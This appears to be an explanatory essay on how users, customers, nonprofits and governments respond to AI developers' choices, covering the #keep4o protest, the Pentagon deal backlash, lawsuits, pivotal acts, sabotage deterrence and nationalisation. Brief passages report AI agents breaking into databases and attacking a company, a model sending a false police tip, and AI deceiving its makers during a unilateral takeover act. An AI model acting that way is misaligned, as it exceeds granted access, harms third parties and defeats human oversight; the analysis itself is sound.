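On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours, after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers, and restored GPT-4o for them.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal. Others had practical reasons to object. VentureBeat reports that some had built their work around GPT-4o's speed and its ability to handle images and sound as well as text. Lai concluded that losing the choice of model was a major reason individual complaints turned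 into a collective protest about users' rights.

The protesters in her sample objected to the new model's manner and to having no time to prepare, and some thought OpenAI should not be able to take away something so personal without asking them. Her sample can't show how most ChatGPT users felt, because people who post about a model's removal are likely to care about it more than others do.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with several other models, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

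That percentage makes the group seem smaller than it was. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million a few weeks later, and 0.1% of that is about 250,000 people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, so more than 0.1% of the people who could choose it used it.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". The campaigners complained that OpenAI had broken promises about how long the model would last and had failed to give "plenty of notice", a phrase Altman had used in August. App users got 15 days' notice, while developers who used the chat version of GPT-4o in their own products got about three months. OpenAI could reply that it had kept the model for six months after first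 trying to replace it, but it could easily have announced the retirement date earlier.

This time the protest failed. OpenAI had fewer subscribers to lose, because most people had moved to newer models. Those who remained could cancel, and they could still find a version of GPT-4o in other companies' apps, because OpenAI had left the model available to developers, though with no assurance that this would last. If OpenAI had published the weights, the campaigners could have paid someone to run the model for as long as they liked. Their strong attachment to GPT-4o is poor evidence that OpenAI was wrong. The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and a model that flatters its users may be bad for some of those who most want to keep it.

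### ChatGPT and Claude after the Pentagon deal

People who objected to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon could switch more easily because Anthropic had just refused the same terms and its app was free to download. OpenAI announced the deal on Friday 27 February 2026. The next day, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295%, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use. Average daily removals from 28 February to 3 March were three times the average for the previous 30 days.

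According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Republic World (2026), new American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, to about 17% below Friday's level. In the same figures, Claude's downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most popular on all phones by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Users also complained, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday.

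These figures are better evidence of a burst of protest than of customers switching. Removing an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and neither company published its cancellation numbers. Sensor Tower gave percentages without the underlying counts, so a fourfold rise could involve a small share of users. Many people who downloaded Claude may also have kept ChatGPT, which remained far larger.

Most of the anger was about what OpenAI had agreed to. Altman conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He said OpenAI would amend the contract so that the Pentagon would not use its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, and he urged the government to reverse its ban on Anthropic. The loss of users probably influenced this response, but some of OpenAI's own employees also criticized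 the company, so we can't tell from the timing how much influence the loss of users had.

Few of the protesters seem to have doubted that an AI company has the right to decide whom to work for. They were rewarding one company for its choice and punishing another for its choice. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "applaudable" for a company to defend its ethics and business choices against the government.

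The refusal that attracted new users to Claude worried some of Anthropic's business customers. A person can switch apps to support Anthropic without risk, but a company with government contracts could lose them, so it may avoid Anthropic even if its managers agree with the refusal.

### Companies that Anthropic won't serve

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access, whatever it used Claude for. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to advance China's military and its AI industry. Amodei later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost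 Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Zhipu, a Chinese rival, responded at once by offering Claude's customers free usage if they switched to its models. Others kept using Claude without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using the accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

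These figures cover only the use that Anthropic detected and could attribute, so they are little help in estimating how many individuals or smaller companies also break the rule. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it has long campaigned for tighter limits on China's access to AI technology. The figures also don't show that the rule failed, because it may have kept out far more use than it let through, particularly by multinational companies that can't easily hide who owns them.

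People who evade a rule rarely explain why. A developer that opens accounts under false names might believe Anthropic has no right to exclude it because of its nationality, or it might just want cheap training data. The Singapore subsidiary's objection is easier to understand. The rule took effect immediately, and the company could not regain access by changing its conduct, because Anthropic had excluded it for its ownership. Clearer announcements encouraged better comments in the Reddit experiment, but they would not solve either problem.

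Evasion also affects honest users. Anthropic defended the hidden limit in Fable 5 by saying it would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which Understanding AI took to mean rivals, especially in China. Academic researchers who had followed the rules then received worse answers because of other people's violations.

### Using several suppliers

A business that has built a model into its products can't switch as easily as someone using a phone app, so many businesses prepare before a dispute begins. They can write software that works with several developers' models, keep an open-weight model in reserve, or negotiate their own terms, as the banks did over data retention.

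Surveys from 2025 give some idea of how common this is. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers, and 37% said their companies used five or more AI models, up from 29% a year earlier. Another investor, Menlo Ventures, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025.

| Menlo Ventures survey, mid-2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed their main supplier in the past year | 11% |
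| Upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier | 66% |
| Made no change | 23% |
| AI workloads that ran on open models | 13%, down from 19% six months earlier |

Using several models was common, but few companies left a supplier. Some of the five models could have come from the same developer, and companies often use different models because each is better at a different task, rather than to guard against losing one. Both investors have stakes in AI companies, including Menlo's in Anthropic. More importantly, both surveys came before the events of 2026. The June shutdown of Fable 5 gave every customer a reason to arrange a substitute, and the share that has done so is probably higher now.

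A backup model protects a company only if it works when needed. Instructions refined for Claude may produce worse results with another model, so the company has to keep testing both models. An open model running on the company's own machines also protects it against US export controls, which a second American supplier would not.

In the software company example, a second supplier cut the cost of switching from 40,000 dollars to 10,000 and made it sensible to leave without complaining. A developer whose customers have all prepared this way can't impose unpopular terms for long. But customers can send more of their requests elsewhere without saying so, so the developer may lose some of their business without learning why, as the Nigerian railway did.

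### People with no contract to cancel

AI developers affect many people who have never been their customers and so cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. In autumn 2026, for example, reporters described how one of Anthropic's models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health database.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both incidents. The fund and three other nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing and deploying certain advanced models, and to prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight,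 according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
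- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks
- putting models into use that could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the health or property of a whole community.

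To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which would normally exclude people who merely fear a disaster. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may get past this first obstacle.

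Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings gave the companies' critics evidence to use in court.

Unlike most of the customers and users in the earlier disputes, these plaintiffs directly reject the developers' right to decide. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes the complaint's claim that no industry has "the right to self-regulate" such dangerous products. Better notice or different terms of service would not satisfy that objection. The nonprofits' case is difficult because they have to show that developing a powerful model is unlawful now, although no statute forbids it,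 and a judge may well think a decision this large belongs to a legislature. An order against five American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. No court had ruled by mid-November, and Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* pointed out that nothing had changed for people who use the chatbots.

State governments can sue on the public's behalf and have more resources. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking to prohibit OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. The request may have added to the pressure,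 but in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI linked the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. It ended the pause on 1 October.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the slowdown that Amodei had proposed in an essay six days earlier. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They will have trouble proving a loss, since none of the endorsements set a limit on any company's speed.

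These subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company deciding alone to slow its own work for safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The nonprofits and the subscribers could both win, because a court order to stop is not an agreement between competitors.

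## If one developer gained a decisive lead

Customers can leave a developer, rivals can release competing models and governments can issue orders because no developer is far ahead of everyone else. If one company had a system capable enough to disable every competing AI project in the world before anyone could stop it, that company could impose a decision on people who had never used its products, without their cooperation.

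No developer had a decisive lead in late 2026. But METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, and a developer whose models speed up work on their successors might turn a lead of a few months into a much bigger one.

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that would settle humanity's future for the better. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term dates from 2015 and became common only after the institute published a series of conversations in 2021. The original definition covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky's circle kept it narrow so that researchers couldn't call just any useful work decisive. Under this definition, raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 51% would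 be a great achievement but not a pivotal act.

A pivotal act need not hurt anyone. One early example was making digital copies of fifty researchers and running them 10,000 times faster, which would give them centuries to work on safety. The best-known example is "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky offered it to show roughly how powerful a system would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, not as a recommendation.

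People who think a pivotal act is necessary reason as follows:

1. An AI far more capable than people, with goals its makers didn't intend, would probably kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake.
2. Once one developer can build such an AI, several others will be able to within a few years, because chips are widespread and methods keep improving.
3. At least one of them will build it carelessly.
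4. A developer that only keeps its own AI safe therefore postpones the disaster without preventing it.
5. No mild measure would stop the others.
6. A careful developer should therefore use its AI to stop them while few others have one.

On this view, anyone who objects to the sixth step has to compare the act with everyone's death rather than with today's peaceful world. The first step matters most, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% will probably think ordinary regulation is worth trying first.

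The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because the first developer to attempt such an act would probably have overestimated its AI's safety. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international agreement banning this kind of AI, as he and Nate Soares proposed in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Critch's argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a developer should not even plan to shut down its rivals by force, which for him includes hacking and threats as well as physical sabotage. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that an unsafe project will probably appear if the world lets every project continue. His argument against the plan has seven steps:

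1. The plan needs staff who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary for years.
2. Other companies will hear of it, because people change jobs and talk.
3. Those companies will stop cooperating and will fear for their property, and even for their safety if an attack goes wrong.
4. Frightened rivals will work faster and take more risks, since whoever comes second loses control of the future.
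5. The developer will expect them to resist, so it will feel pressed to act before it is ready.
6. The plan therefore makes catastrophe more likely before anyone carries it out.
7. It is also unnecessary, because the developer could show its earlier systems to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology.

The first five steps are predictions about how people behave, and Critch supports them with reasoning, not data. The second is easy to believe, since even Amodei's memo to his staff about OpenAI's Pentagon deal leaked. A developer could restrict the plan to a handful of people, but the engineers who built the tools would have to know something about it, and hiding its purpose from colleagues would exclude the people most likely to notice a mistake.

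A big lead may frighten rivals whether or not the leading developer plans to use it, because they can see the lead but not the developer's intentions. A developer that sincerely promised never to attack anyone might therefore cause almost as much racing as one that planned to attack.

How much the extra racing matters depends on how likely the developer is to get far enough ahead to act. Let *b* be the risk of catastrophe without the plan. With the plan, the developer gets far enough ahead with probability *s*, and a risk *a* remains after its act. Otherwise the plan has only made rivals race harder, which adds *d* to the risk. The plan lowers the total risk only if

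*s × (b − a) > (1 − s) × d*

With invented values of 30% for *b*, 5% for *a* and 20% for *s*, the plan does more harm than good if it adds more than 6.25 percentage points to the risk through racing. If the developer instead has a 90% chance of succeeding, no amount of added risk from racing could outweigh the benefit. Critch's argument is therefore a good reason for a company with several close competitors not to plan a pivotal act, but a much weaker one for a company that already has a decisive lead.

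Critch has two other arguments that do apply to such a company. First, the AI that carries out the attack might be deceiving its makers, in which case *a* could be larger than *b*. Second, he thinks it matters who acts. He wants humanity to develop ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but does not want AI companies to plan them.

### Secrecy, speed and consent afterwards

Readers of Critch's essay mostly objected to the seventh step. One replied that giving the job to the United Nations is no use if nobody can persuade it to care. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic's demonstration of what Mythos could do got the attention of several governments within weeks, as Critch would have predicted. But the White House Accord set no limit on how fast companies could develop AI, even after OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

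In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions bring about the change together. His example was an "immune system" for AI, in which states and companies would make the internet more secure and install devices that can disable computers running rogue AI. Each would do its part under its own laws, so nobody would have reason to fear a sudden attack by one company.

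Yudkowsky answered that this sounds gentler only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about a country that refused. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening any adequate measure would be. His challenge is fair, although a frightening power is less dangerous if several institutions have to agree before anyone can use it.

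Another reader worried that every additional participant would slow the project down, when careful developers are probably already slower than careless ones. The reader compared this to American regulators who delayed COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The regulators reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but the shortage of tests harmed more people. The same reader wanted open debate about pivotal acts, because a developer that had never discussed the idea might improvise one at the last minute. Critch could accept this argument against secrecy without wanting any company to carry out such an act.

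Success might not win the company consent afterwards. People might well be grateful if it prevented a disaster and then cured several diseases. But many would doubt that there had been a disaster to prevent, because they would never see it, though they would see what the company had done to its rivals. Their approval would also mean little if they had no way to refuse. A mistaken company would expect the same gratitude as a correct one, so the hope of later consent gives a company no reason to check its judgement.

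### The rumour about Anthropic

In August 2026 people argued publicly about whether Anthropic expected to be in such a position. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Baker saw this as a vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI.

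Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic engineer, said it was completely false and that the company worried about concentrated economic power, according to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*. Xataka adds that Baker withdrew the claim but still objected that regulation concentrates power in a few companies and politicians.

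Amodei replied in a long post on 15 August. The post didn't directly address the alleged remark, as David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out, but it did address the idea behind it. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because the best models need so much computing power, but that this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes his preferred remedy as rules that restrain the leading companies and leave room for open-weight models. Amodei also supported an oversight body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

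Baker's claim is weak evidence because it came second-hand from people he didn't name, and he seems to have dropped it. Anthropic's employees can't know everything Amodei has said in private, so their denials don't settle the matter either. Even if Amodei did predict that one company would outlast the rest, that wouldn't show he planned to eliminate them.

The episode gives some support to Critch's third step, because a rumour alone made people suspect Anthropic of wanting control. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise. Sacks opposed a new regulator partly for that reason. Suspicion of a developer's ambitions can therefore turn people against oversight that would restrain that developer.

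### Deterrence by sabotage

A foreign government that suspected a developer of seeking dominance could sabotage its project. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states would have reason to carry out such sabotage, because no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it. The rival could use that AI to defeat everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

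"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. A state might begin with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, and eventually bomb data centres. Expecting this should deter governments from trying for dominance. The paper recommends that governments agree on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres away from cities and use inspections to reassure one another.

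Deterrence of this kind requires a state to detect a bid for dominance early enough to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments mostly watch chips and data centres and could miss a sudden improvement in methods. They could also attack because of a false alarm. Even with Anthropic's own data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign spy would usually know less.

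The developer's government also has to know who attacked the developer and why. A company may blame a ruined training run on a software fault, in which case the sabotage delays the project but deters nobody. Or it may blame the wrong country. An attacker could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the secrecy that makes a covert attack less likely to start a war.

Sabotage must also stop short of war. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three RAND researchers, criticises the proposal on this point. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but here a state would have to strike a country that had not attacked it, and the target might well treat that as the start of a war. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) adds that the limits are unclear and that an attack might only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example,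 wrecked many of Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010 but did not end the programme.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 that deterrence has never required perfect detection or precise limits. A government that merely thinks sabotage is likely may indeed decide not to risk it. But uncertainty also makes mistakes more likely, and it will not deter a government that thinks victory is near.

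The proposal is about states, but companies run the leading American projects. Officials in Beijing would have no reliable way to tell whether Washington had directed a company's bid for dominance, and they might respond the same way even if it hadn't. A private company's lead would therefore expose its whole country to attack, which gives that country's government a strong reason to take control first.

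### From partnership to takeover

The US government has already taken some steps in that direction. Constantin reported that by July 2026 it was deciding which companies could use new models. In June, Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the government might also become a part-owner of the developers.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalisation. He wants the American left to demand that the government seize the AI companies without seriously compensating their owners, and he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people call for central control of every powerful technology, and that the country should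 again reject such calls.

Some industry leaders think governments could nationalise AI companies. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the military contractor Palantir, warning that companies that threaten office jobs and refuse to help the military risk being nationalised. Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if a government built human-level AI, though he didn't expect that to happen on the current path.

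A takeover would be easier to order than to carry out, because the government could seize the weights and data centres but would still need the people who know how the system works. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*, written about Hegseth's ultimatum in February, argues that scientists help the government because they think they are working for the good guys, and that threats of seizure destroy that belief. Some scientists would leave, while others might stay because they feared what would happen to the system without them.

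Who controlled the system would probably depend on when the government acted. The export order of June 2026 showed that the US government will intervene before a developer has anything close to a decisive lead, but the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A company whose AI could defeat any cyberattack and disable its opponents' computers might be able to refuse, although its staff would still live under American law and its data centres would still need electricity. Officials therefore have most reason to act when a lead is visible but not yet decisive, and a company that expected this would have reason to hide its progress.

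Nationalisation would also leave the lead in place. The power to disable everyone else's AI would pass from a chief executive to a president, who also commands an army. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said he was willing to give up control to the right combination of governments, but feared that a single government would abuse it.

### The same act with three kinds of approval

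Suppose a company with an excellent record finds strong evidence that its rivals' next models will escape human control. It can use its own AI to disable the computers training those models, in every country, without injuring anyone or interrupting ordinary services. The company is right about the danger, but nobody outside it can confirm this yet.

| Objection | Company alone | With its government's approval | Under a multinational mandate |
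|---|---|---|---|
| It may be wrong about the danger | Remains | Weaker if officials test the evidence | Weaker still if several countries test it |
| The act is illegal | Remains | Removed at home, if a statute allows it | Removed in countries that join and change their laws |
| The people affected had no say | Remains | Removed only for the company's own country | Removed for democracies that join |
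| The company gains by disabling rivals | Remains | Remains | Removed if the mandate takes away the gain |
| Other states may retaliate | Remains | Stronger, because a state has now attacked them | Removed for states that join |
| Approval takes too long | Does not arise | Minor | Serious |
| Someone may misuse the system later | Remains | Remains | Weaker if no member can use it alone |

If the company acted alone, its record would help only with the first objection. People sometimes accept force by someone with no authority. Bus passengers would accept one of them grabbing the steering wheel from a drunk driver, because they can all see that the driver is drunk. But outsiders couldn't see the company's evidence, which would be on its own computers. If the company published it, rivals might stop voluntarily or hurry to protect themselves. If the company kept it secret, it would be asking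 everyone to trust a business that had just disabled its competitors.

Ordinary users might object less than this suggests, since people in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey cared more about safety than about who wrote the rules. But few of them were likely to have imagined a company attacking other companies' computers.

Government approval would reassure many Americans, particularly if Congress had passed a law for such emergencies. A private assurance from the president would do much less, because it would give the company political protection without legal authority. Approval could make the act harder to accept abroad. China might treat an attack on its data centres by a rogue company as a crime, but it would see one approved by the US government as an act of the American state. If the government had also bought a stake in the company, it would profit from the damage to foreign rivals, and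 even allies would wonder about its motives.

A multinational mandate answers the most objections, but it would be hardest to get when it was most needed. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If both agreed that the danger was real, each could order its own developers to stop, without any need for sabotage. Sabotage by the company is useful mainly against a country that refuses to stop, and a mandate which that country rejects won't prevent it from retaliating. Buchanan and Keohane would add that the consent of states isn't enough when some of them don't represent their own citizens.

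Delay is the other serious difficulty. The EU needed five months to get one of its agencies access to a single Anthropic model. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify action and who could order it. This would be close to the emergency shutdown capability that Critch wants humanity to have. They could also divide control, so that several countries had to approve each use of the system. But the company's engineers would still understand the system best, so governments would need their own independent experts to tell whether it was obeying the limits they had set.
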